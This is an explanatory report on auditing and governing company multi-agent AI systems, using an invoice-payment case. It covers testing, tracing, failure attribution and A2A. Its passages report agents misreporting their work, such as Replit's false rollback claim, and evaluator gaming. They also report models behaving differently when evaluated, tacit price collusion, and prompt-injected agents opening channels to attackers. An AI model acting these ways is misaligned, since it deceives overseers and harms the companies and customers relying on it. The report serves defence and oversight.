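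A trial in which everything works properly may never trigger the safeguards. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest introducing faults on purpose, such as missing sub-agents, corrupted messages, late replies and contradictory results. The testers then measure whether the whole system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers from it. Engineers call this chaos testing. The tests for the invoice agents could include these:

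| Deliberate fault | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| The finance application makes a payment, but its confirmation gets lost | The agent tries again, and the supplier still receives only one payment |
| A tester stops the orchestrator just after the supplier's entry changes | Every sub-agent stops within ten minutes, and the new account stays unconfirmed |
| Three payments of $8,400 arrive at the same moment | Two go out, and the third waits |
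| The assistant reports a call that never took place | The software finds no such call in the phone log and holds the payment |

Because agents' behavior varies from run to run, testers have to repeat each test. Testing five kinds of fault at six points in the system takes 30 tests, or 600 runs if each test runs 20 times. Testing every pair of faults would take another 8,700 runs. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the computing cost of testing whole systems can become prohibitive. A company therefore has to choose which faults to test, and it makes sense to begin with those that could move money or delete data.

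### A shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic conducted one of the few public trials of agents running a business together. In the first phase, in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, The Decoder reports. In the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set business goals. Every financial decision needed its approval, a control similar to segregation of duties.

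The second agent, which acted as chief executive, had mixed results. Anthropic found that the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away. The chief executive approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused over 100. If Anthropic had counted only discounts and free items, the second agent would have looked like a clear success.

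The shop became profitable, but Anthropic had also moved to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and changed the software. The trial therefore can't show how much the chief executive contributed. The stakes were also low, and a shop in an AI company's office is an unusual business.

Public accounts of multi-agent failures in ordinary companies are scarce. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases record only harms that have become public, and that companies worried about their reputation have little reason to report the rest. Companies may therefore be repeating mistakes that others have already caught internally.

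### Evaluators with the same blind spots

Claudius and its chief executive ran on the same model, which may help explain why approval came so easily. The same problem affects testing, because companies often use a language model to grade test runs that a person would otherwise have to read. If that model makes the same mistakes as the agents, it will pass their errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test runs fail, and the evaluator catches only 40 of the failures. The company then measures a 4% failure rate when the true rate is 10%. Switching to another vendor's model may help only slightly, since models from different vendors share many errors. Reid and colleagues warn that an evaluator may also defer to the agent it is grading. If developers train an agent on the evaluator's scores, the agent can learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

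Payment tests can mostly avoid this problem because ordinary software can compare the fake bank's records, which show whether money moved, with the phone log, which shows whether anybody called. Other outcomes, such as whether a customer received a fair reply, need judgement. For these, people can regrade some of the runs that the evaluator passed. In the example above, 60 of the 960 passed runs are really failures, so a random sample of 100 should contain about six.

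Even accurate grades measure only how the agents behaved in the test. The agents and the links between them may change after deployment, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between testers' simplified simulations and real use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that small changes in wording can alter test results, and that models may behave differently during evaluation.

A company can narrow the gap by testing with realistic volumes of data and continuing to test the live system. For example, it could create a dummy supplier whose old and new bank accounts both belong to the company. Once a month, a tester would email a change of bank details with a small invoice, then check whether the payment is held until someone confirms the change by phone. If it isn't, the money only moves between the company's own accounts.

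## Can the records show what happened?

If a payment goes out before anybody has confirmed the account, somebody has to find out why. For the $8,400 payment, an investigator would start with what each application recorded:

```
Email:             10:39:50  employee@example.com  read message 5521
Supplier records:  10:45:02  supplier-service      edited S-118 (request 88213)
Finance:           10:42:07  finance-automation    paid $8,400 (payment 6107)
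```

Nothing in these lines shows that they belong to the same task, because each application recorded a different login and gave the work its own number. The supplier-records application's clock also runs four minutes fast, which makes the change of bank details look later than the payment. An investigator who trusted the times would conclude that the money went to the old account.

Logs also expire at different times. Suppose the company keeps its email log for 90 days and its finance log for seven years. If the supplier complains after four months, the payment is still on file, but the evidence that an agent read the email is gone. The agents' contexts, if anyone kept them, are stored separately on the platform that runs them. The platform may also have shortened a context during the task, as OpenClaw did with Yue's.

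### One identifier for the whole task

Engineers who run large websites have long had this problem, and they solve it with tracing. Under OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing, each task gets a random trace identifier. Each step, called a span, has its own identifier and records which step started it. When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier with the request, and the second program attaches it to its own records.

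OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for what agents do, such as `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The invoice task might look like this:

```
trace 7c1e4f
  invoke_agent assistant                    10:39:48
    execute_tool read_email                 10:39:50
    invoke_agent supplier-records-agent     10:40:55
      execute_tool update_supplier          10:41:02
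    invoke_agent payments-agent             10:41:58
      execute_tool release_payment          10:42:07
```

The assistant started both of the other agents, so its clock alone can settle which of them worked first.

If the connector to the supplier-records application drops the identifier, the trace still shows that an agent called `update_supplier`, but it is no longer linked to the application's own entry, which contains the old and new account numbers. The investigator has to match the two by time and supplier, which is easy if S-118 changed once that morning but guesswork if it changed several times. If an agent drops the identifier instead, everything it starts afterwards begins a new trace, and a payment can look as though nobody requested it.

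If a trace is missing a step in the middle, the gap usually shows because later steps refer to a parent that isn't there. A missing last step leaves no such reference, but the company can detect it by comparing counts with another record. If the bank statement shows 1,000 payments by agents last month and the traces contain 988, then 12 payments are missing from the traces.

Even an unbroken trace covers only one task. If one employee's assistant changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and another employee's assistant arranges a payment on Tuesday, only the supplier's entry connects the two traces. The supplier-records application could store Monday's trace identifier next to the new account number, so that Tuesday's payment record can include that identifier.

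Two common settings also make traces less useful to auditors. Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or broken software, and a sample is enough for that, but a company that keeps 1% of its traces has only a 1% chance of still having the one it needs. The conventions make recording prompts and tool inputs optional because these can be sensitive, so a trace may show that an agent made a payment but not which account it went to.

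### A record for the invoice

Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, call for audit logs that cover the whole chain from an agent's reasoning to its action. A trace provides the order of the steps, but an auditor also needs to see the authority behind them and the checks along the way. For the original payment, before the company added any safeguards, a fuller record might read as follows:

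| Field | Entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 7c1e4f | Connects the record to the other steps |
| Requester | employee@example.com, through assistant 3.1 | Who approved it? |
| Acting agent | Payments agent 2.0, with its model version and a hash of its instructions | Under what conditions? |
| Delegated authority | Release up to $10,000, from the finance department | Who approved it, and under what conditions? |
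| Inputs | Invoice INV-2071. Supplier entry S-118, revision 12, account ending 4417 | Under what conditions? |
| Origin of inputs | Supplier-records agent 1.4 wrote revision 12 on November 30, from outside email 5521 | Under what conditions? |
| Policy result | $10,000 limit: passed. Call to supplier: no check exists | With which safeguards? |
| Reviewer | None | Who approved it, and with which safeguards? |
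| Action | Paid $8,400 to account ending 4417, November 30, 10:42:07 | What happened |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment at 10:42:09 | What happened |
| Reversal | Finance asked the bank to recall the payment at 15:20. No money returned yet | With which safeguards? |

The revision number matters because somebody may correct the supplier's entry later, and the investigator needs to see the version the agent read. "No check exists" is more useful than a blank, which could mean that the check passed, crashed or was never built. The bank's answer to the recall may take days, so the software should add it as a new entry and leave the earlier entries unchanged.

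### Finding the step that mattered

An investigation can fail because the record has gaps. Even with a complete record, it can fail because the decisive step is hard to find or because no single step was decisive.

Better analysis can't do much about gaps in the records. According to *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, showed that full traces and reproducible environments improve attribution. Attribution benchmarks generally start from one assembled record, but most companies would first have to assemble theirs.

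*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the decisive step in a complete record. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs, averaging about nine steps each, and hand-crafted systems produced the other 58, averaging about 52. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models then tried to find both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of runs and the step in only 14.2%.

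Results improved a lot in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then follow suspected errors along those links. On Who&When, this identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of runs and the faulty step in 52.7%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) worked backwards from the final result through the handoffs, and also tested much longer runs from the LongRCA benchmark.

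Two other papers train programs on failures with known causes. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for telling words in each step, while *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations. Both were tested on *Who&When Pro*, which replays the successful start of a run exactly and then plants an error.

| Method | Failed runs | Source of the errors | Decisive step found |
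|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the 2025 study | Who&When, 184 runs | Agents' own mistakes | 14.2% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When, 184 runs | Agents' own mistakes | 52.7% |
| CoLFA (Luo and colleagues) | LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | Agents' own mistakes | 23.6% |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | TraceElephant, 218 runs | Agents' own mistakes | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Planted by researchers | 90.9% |
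| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, 1,251 runs | Planted by researchers | 91.4% |

The scores above 90% are probably weak evidence of performance on real failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that, for two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. It read one step at a time, so it can't have checked that step against the rest of the run. The planted errors evidently had recognisable wording. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. A company buying an attribution tool should ask whether the vendor tested it on natural failures.

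Length is the other big obstacle. When Luo and colleagues asked a model to read a complete LongRCA run and name the decisive step, it was right about 1% of the time. Each run is roughly 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. CoLFA's answer was within five steps of the right one in 36% of runs, so it can sometimes give an investigator a place to start reading.

Luo and colleagues used small, cheap models on those runs, and stronger ones might do better. But on Who&When, CoLFA found the step about as often with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (46.2%) as with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash (46.7%). Both models were given the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator often won't have.

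### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis avoid relying on people's labels. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock, and collected 62 failures that kept recurring. A second model read each failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The software then restored the simulation to just before that step, took the replacement action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times for each failed run.

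An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore compared each model's repairs with restarts from the same step that kept the original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over those restarts, though its lead over the other 12 models wasn't statistically significant. Every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures.

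This is closer to enterprise work than most of the benchmarks, but each run had only one agent. To replay a failure, a company also needs an environment it can restore exactly. It could replay the invoice case with copies of its applications and a fake bank, if it had kept the inputs and the agents' versions. Replay also finds a change that would have prevented the failure, such as holding the payment, but that change may come well after the trouble began.

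### When no single step is to blame

Suppose four agents each give the same customer a $300 credit. Each agent may give up to $500, but company policy limits each customer to $1,000 in total, and this customer now has $1,200. Cancelling any one credit would bring the total down to $900, so all four credits pass the test for a decisive step. Choosing the earliest would be arbitrary, since that agent did the same thing as the others.

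The usual benchmarks can't measure how well a method handles such cases, because they require an answer for every run. Results in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) hint that the problem is real. Three people independently marked the critical error in each failed run. They agreed very closely on runs averaging 29 steps (κ = 0.91) but less closely on coding runs averaging 120 (κ = 0.67), and they reached no majority on about 8% of the coding runs. Some of those runs may have been hard to read, but others may have had several equally good answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore judges attribution from several perspectives, and looks at the reasons given for each failure and what the agent should have done instead.

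In the invoice case, any of the three agents could have prevented the payment, but no software rule required any of them to. An investigator who has to name an agent will name one anyway, and the company may then rewrite that agent's instructions without adding the missing check. The report form should allow the answer "no agent broke a rule, and a check was missing". That finding goes to the process owner, who can add the check.

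### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this written reasoning helps investigators find faults. When Xu and Gao removed it from one system's logs, the accuracy of three language models at identifying the faulty step fell from 56–59% to 11–15%.

The same experiment shows why a company shouldn't treat an agent's written reasoning as the cause of an error. In one run, the agent wrote that a book was ready to be placed when it hadn't found the book. The researchers had added an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step to produce an error. The reasoning showed where the run went wrong, but someone who read only the reasoning could have blamed carelessness.

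A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates the rest of its text, with no guarantee that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the action. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, where they asked small open models to find the faulty step in other agents' runs. One model, Qwen 7B, answered correctly in at most 14% of the shorter Who&When runs, while a simple program that read the model's internal activations found the step in 48%. The program had learned from labelled examples, which may explain some of the difference, but the model's answers probably left out information that the model had.

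Asking an agent for an explanation afterwards is even riskier. The agent may no longer have the original context, and it will usually give a plausible answer anyway. For example, Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

The record should therefore label reasoning as the agent's statement and keep it separate from what other software observed. If the payments agent wrote "the supplier confirmed the new account", the company can check that claim against the phone log. To find out whether a sentence in the email caused the payment, the company can remove the sentence and replay the task several times. If the agent pays the new account just as often without it, the sentence probably wasn't the cause.

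Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift until people can no longer read it, in which case even a complete log would be of little use as evidence. Structured handoffs reduce this risk because the fields keep their meaning.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

An investigator also has to know that nobody has changed the records. One common method is to chain them together with hashes:

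```
h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))
```

`H` is the hash function, and each record's hash, `h_i`, depends on the hash before it. If somebody changes the origin of the bank details from "email" to "phone call", that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, though, so the company should send the latest hash every hour to a separate system with a different administrator. An attacker could then rewrite at most the past hour without leaving evidence.

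Chaining protects a record only once it is written, so if the assistant reports a call that never took place, the chain will preserve the false report.

Full logging also threatens privacy. A complete record of a personnel agent's work would include a leave request that mentions an employee's surgery, and people without access to the personnel system might be able to read it in the log. A log that covers every application would also attract thieves. Keeping less reduces these risks but may leave an investigator without a crucial message.

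A reasonable compromise is to keep the sequence of events for a long time and the contents for a shorter one. The long-term record for the invoice would show that the assistant read message 5521 and would include a hash of the message, while the message stayed in the email system under the usual access rules. If somebody later produced a copy, the hash would show whether it was genuine. The company could delete the message when it had to without breaking the chain. For short or predictable contents, such as a diagnosis, an ordinary hash isn't enough, because somebody could hash a list of likely diagnoses and look for a match. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this.

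The shorter period still has to be longer than suppliers usually take to complain about an unpaid invoice. An investigator who needs to read the contents should have to request access, and the log should record the request too.

### Reconstructing finished work

The most direct way to find out whether the records are good enough is to have a reviewer who didn't build or run the agents use them. She receives only the records of some completed tasks and can't question the staff involved or the agents. For each task, she writes down what happened, in order, and answers the three audit questions.

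Somebody then has to compare the reviewer's account with what happened, so part of the sample should be tasks whose history the company knows independently. The monthly test with the dummy supplier is ideal, because the tester knows which email went out, whether anybody called and where the money went. The rest should be ordinary tasks chosen at random, which the reviewer can check with the people involved once her account is final.

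For the invoice, a correct reconstruction would have to include these facts:

- The new bank details came from an email.
- The supplier-records agent saved them before the payments agent read them.
- Nobody called the supplier.
- The finance department had approved the payment limit, and nobody had approved the new account.

An answer of "the records don't show this" should count as a gap in the records. A confident wrong answer is worse, because in a real investigation the company would act on it. The reviewer in this case might give such an answer if she trusted the fast clock.

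If she reconstructs 18 of 20 tasks correctly, the sample is too small to show that the records are nearly always good enough. But each of the two failures points to a particular missing identifier, expired log or blank field that somebody can fix.

The company should include some tasks that are almost as old as its shortest retention period, because records that look complete on the day of the task may have gaps three months later. It can also secretly withhold one application's log to see whether the reviewer notices. If she explains the whole payment without the supplier-records log, she has guessed the missing part, and an investigator of a real loss might do the same.

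## What changes when another organisation runs some of the agents?

A reviewer needs the records to reconstruct a payment, and they are harder to get when several companies hold them. Suppose each of the three agents in the invoice case came with a different vendor's software: the assistant with the email system, the supplier-records agent with the supplier database and the payments agent with the finance application. Each vendor wrote its agent's instructions, chose the model and keeps some of the logs.

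Suppose too that S-118, the supplier waiting for its $8,400, starts using a billing agent. The agent writes from the address S-118's clerk used, in the same polite English, and nobody at the company notices the difference.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. With each successive tier, a company has less control over the whole system.

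| Tier | What the company can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Every agent's instructions, versions and logs | Any agent, and any link between agents | All the agents |
| Federated governance: several organisations share rules | Its own agents, and whatever the rules make others disclose | Its own agents, and the rules by negotiation | Its own agents, and others only through the rules |
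| Open environment: no common authority exists | Its own agents, and the messages that reach them | Its own agents | Its own agents and their connections |

Two examples of federated governance are an online marketplace with terms for sellers' agents and a company whose two divisions each govern their own agents under common rules. Fully automated dealings between companies still seem rare. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but Reid and colleagues note that people still negotiate for the suppliers.

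A company's tier depends on whom its agents may deal with, and that can change quickly. Microsoft (2026) tells developers they can open an existing agent to outside partners with "a few lines of hosting code". If a developer did this to the supplier-records agent, the approval given by the head of accounts payable should lapse, because it covered only links between the company's own agents.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between a supplier that runs an agent for the company and an outside party with its own agent. They treat the company and its software supplier as jointly deploying one agent, so the three agents in the invoice case can stay under singular governance. By contrast, S-118's billing agent works for S-118, and the company doesn't govern it.

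This is a sensible way to decide who answers for an agent, but it can overstate the company's control over it. According to Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, the buyer of a third-party agent gets claims about the agent's behaviour but no control over its code, prompts or tests. The company should ask whether it can read the agent's instructions, get its logs and switch it off without the supplier's help. If it can't, it should plan its safeguards as though the agent belonged to an outsider.

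### Customers' agents in channels built for people

A company can also misjudge its tier because it designed a service for people. When a customer's AI browser fills in a web form or argues with a support agent, the company has a multi-agent system it never tested.

Suppose a support agent wrongly grants 1% of unjustified requests for a $20 credit, and each attempt is independent. A person who tries twice has about a 2% chance of getting a credit, while a customer's agent that tries 200 differently worded requests has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The support agent's error rate is the same in both cases, but it was tolerable only because people give up.

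The company could offer agents a separate channel, but it can't force them to use it. Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the channel for people, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles meant to keep them out. Limits that apply equally to people and agents, such as one credit request per order, are safer.

### What "confirmed" means on each side

A structured handoff helps only if both sides mean the same thing by its fields. Suppose S-118's billing agent sends this:

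```
{
  "supplier_id": "S-118",
  "new_account_ending": "4417",
  "bank_details_confirmed": true
}
```

S-118 uses "confirmed" to mean that its own finance staff checked the number. The company's software treats the field as meaning that somebody at the company called S-118, so it releases the payment. The message passes every format check, and neither side has lied. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree on definitions and that both agents restate the terms before either commits. The restatement has to spell out the meaning ("confirmed by a call from the buyer on December 1"), because two agents can both repeat "confirmed" and still use it in different senses.

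S-118 can also change its billing agent's model or instructions overnight. The company's hashes cover only its own agents, so the company may learn of the change only when the billing agent behaves differently. The company can test against an imitation of the billing agent, but the imitation depends on guesses about how S-118 built the real one. The billing agent's agreement with the company's agents is not an independent check, since they may run on the same commercial model.

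An outside agent also works for somebody with different interests. It may misstate its position to get a better deal, even if nobody told it to. Sellers' pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, by watching how competitors respond. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but the incentive is the same. Companies profit from the higher prices at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to look for this failure in their own agents, and the marketplace or a regulator has to do it.

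### Records, data and deals that cross the boundary

When a payment goes wrong, the company can trace it back only as far as an email from S-118. If any record shows whether a clerk, a billing agent or a thief caused that email, S-118 holds it. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared way to identify agents, and logs that each organisation signs cryptographically. S-118 then couldn't change its logs undetected, but a signature doesn't prove that the logged events happened.

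Data can also reach another organisation without the duties attached to it. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the company's support agent sends her name, address and order history to a carrier's agent in another country. She may have agreed to the use of her address only for delivery, but the carrier's agent receives the data without those terms. If she later asks the company to delete everything, it can delete its own copy but has to ask the carrier to do the same. Reid and colleagues want partners to map in advance which data crosses which borders, and to plan a joint response to leaks. It would be simpler still for the support agent to send only the tracking number.

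Agreements between agents are similarly hard to take back. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

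The buyer's own software could have prevented this by checking the limit again just before the agent committed. A cooling-off period would also help, but only if the marketplace or the seller agrees to one. Sellers may charge for it, because they have to hold the stock in the meantime.

### The Salesloft Drift compromise

Suppliers' software creates a risk even if no agent misunderstands anything. Customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, connect it to applications such as Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that an intruder used stolen Drift access tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thefts began by August 8, 2025, and continued until at least August 18.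 Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially indicated that the campaign didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. But on August 28, Google reported that the compromise was wider. The intruder had also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce later restored its connection to Salesloft's platform but kept Drift disabled.

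This was an integration failure, not a failure between agents. None of these accounts describes one agent misleading another, and ordinary software with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The case is relevant here because one supplier held working tokens for hundreds of other companies' applications. A company that connects agents from ten suppliers may be giving all ten this kind of access.

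Customers also couldn't rely on being notified. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the email integration had exposed one account. In Google Workspace, the intruder could reach only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so narrow connections limited the damage. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the general revocation of tokens. A company should therefore keep a list of every supplier token that gives access to its applications, and be able to revoke any of them itself.

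### What contracts can secure

Contracts can give a company some of the information and influence it loses when another organisation runs an agent. The most familiar example is notice of changes. Salesloft announces new subprocessors, the outside firms that handle data for its services, which in 2026 included a chatbot company. Customers can learn from such a notice who will handle the data, but not whether an agent will behave differently. For the payments agent, the company needs notice of new models, instructions and tools early enough to replay its old invoices before the change takes effect.

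The contract should be just as specific about log access. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" does little to help an investigator trace a missing payment. A better clause would require the supplier to provide, within two working days, a record of every step the agent took on a named task, and to keep those records for as long as the company keeps its own. The contract should also specify whose record counts if the two differ.

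The supplier should have to report suspected incidents by a deadline and send a correction if the scope grows, as it did in the Drift incident. Audit rights should include joint testing, which Reid and colleagues recommend, because an auditor who only reads the supplier's policies won't discover that two agents interpret "confirmed" differently.

Liability clauses determine who pays for a loss, often after a long dispute. If the contract caps the finance software supplier's total liability at one year's fees of $6,000, the company still bears $2,400 of an $8,400 loss. If fifty payments of that size go wrong, the company bears $414,000 of the $420,000 loss.

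A large software supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer, and a company can't negotiate with an unknown customer's AI browser. People enforce contracts too slowly to stop a payment that takes two seconds, though a good contract can help recover the money.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves to its users

Shared technology can work as fast as the agents do. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for how agents find each other and exchange tasks. More than 150 organisations supported it by April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, though they may not all use it with outsiders. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which announced the move in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* give November 2 as the release date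 for version 1.0.0.

Under A2A, each agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. The protocol is designed to let agents work together without seeing each other's memory, plans or tools (*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*). This makes it easier for competitors to connect their agents, but an auditor can't see how the other organisation's agent reached a result. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists several other things the protocol leaves out. The table combines these with points from the specification.

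| Question | What A2A 1.0 provides | What the companies must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent card genuine? | An optional signature | Whether to insist on one, and whether to trust the organisation behind it |
| Who may ask for what? | A duty to check the login on every request | The permissions themselves |
| What if a task needs approval? | A way to pause it and ask | Who approves, and on what evidence |
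| Can the company stop a task? | A cancellation request | What happens if the other agent can't or doesn't cancel |
| What can the other agent do? | Skill names, tags and examples | What those words mean in practice |
| What happened? | Identifiers for tasks and related groups of tasks | Which messages each side keeps, and how to join the traces |
| How does money change hands? | Nothing | A separate payment protocol |

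The pause for approval is one of the more useful features. If S-118's agent needs permission, it can pause its task and ask the company's agent, which can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. The pause authorises nothing, and Ghumare advises sending any credential directly to the agent that needs it, so that agents in between can't read it. But the person asked to approve may see only an explanation written by another company's agent. Her own company's software should add the facts she needs, such as the date of the last call to S-118.

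The record of messages is less reliable when another organisation runs the agent that carries out a task, because that agent decides which messages to keep in its history. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. A company that may need to prove what it agreed should therefore keep its own copy of the messages.

If S-118's billing agent sent new bank details over A2A, a signed card and a valid login would be good evidence that the request came from that agent, and better evidence than an email, which anyone might forge. But an intruder who took over the agent would pass the same checks, so a clerk would still have to call S-118 to confirm the change.

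### Refuse outside agents, or manage them?

A company that doesn't want to deal with outside agents can limit its own agents to narrow tasks and approved connections, and refuse outside agents that identify themselves. This may be enough for high-volume work such as reading claim forms. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent treat any link from an outsider as text and not connect to it. In a Zenity Labs demonstration, a manipulated agent set up a new chat channel to an attacker, which moved the agent outside the system its owner governed.

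Refusing outside agents creates manual work and can lose customers. Suppose ten suppliers' billing agents could submit 200 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices, but staff enter those 200 by hand instead, at four minutes each. That takes about 13 hours a month, or 20 working days a year. Some customers will also go elsewhere if their assistants can't use the service. Others will send agents through the channel for people, where the company can't tell them apart from human users, so a strict ban may leave the company with the outside agents that are hardest to detect.

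With managed access, the company admits agents it can identify and limits what they may do. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January, works somewhat like this. The merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. If checking and testing each supplier's agent takes two days, the company spends 20 days on its ten suppliers and recovers that time in about a year. Recovering it takes longer if the company has to test again after every change a supplier makes.

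Managed access works best with partners the company already has contracts with. Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues identities for strangers' agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, so a hundred agents vouching for a stranger may all belong to one person. Another study of Moltbook counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. A company that lets its agents read such material should first pass it through an agent with no permission to act.

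The company can make a different choice for each action. It could let S-118's agent submit invoices and ask when payment is due, since a mistake in either is easy to correct. It could refuse any change of bank details from an outside agent and send the request to a clerk, who calls the number already on file.
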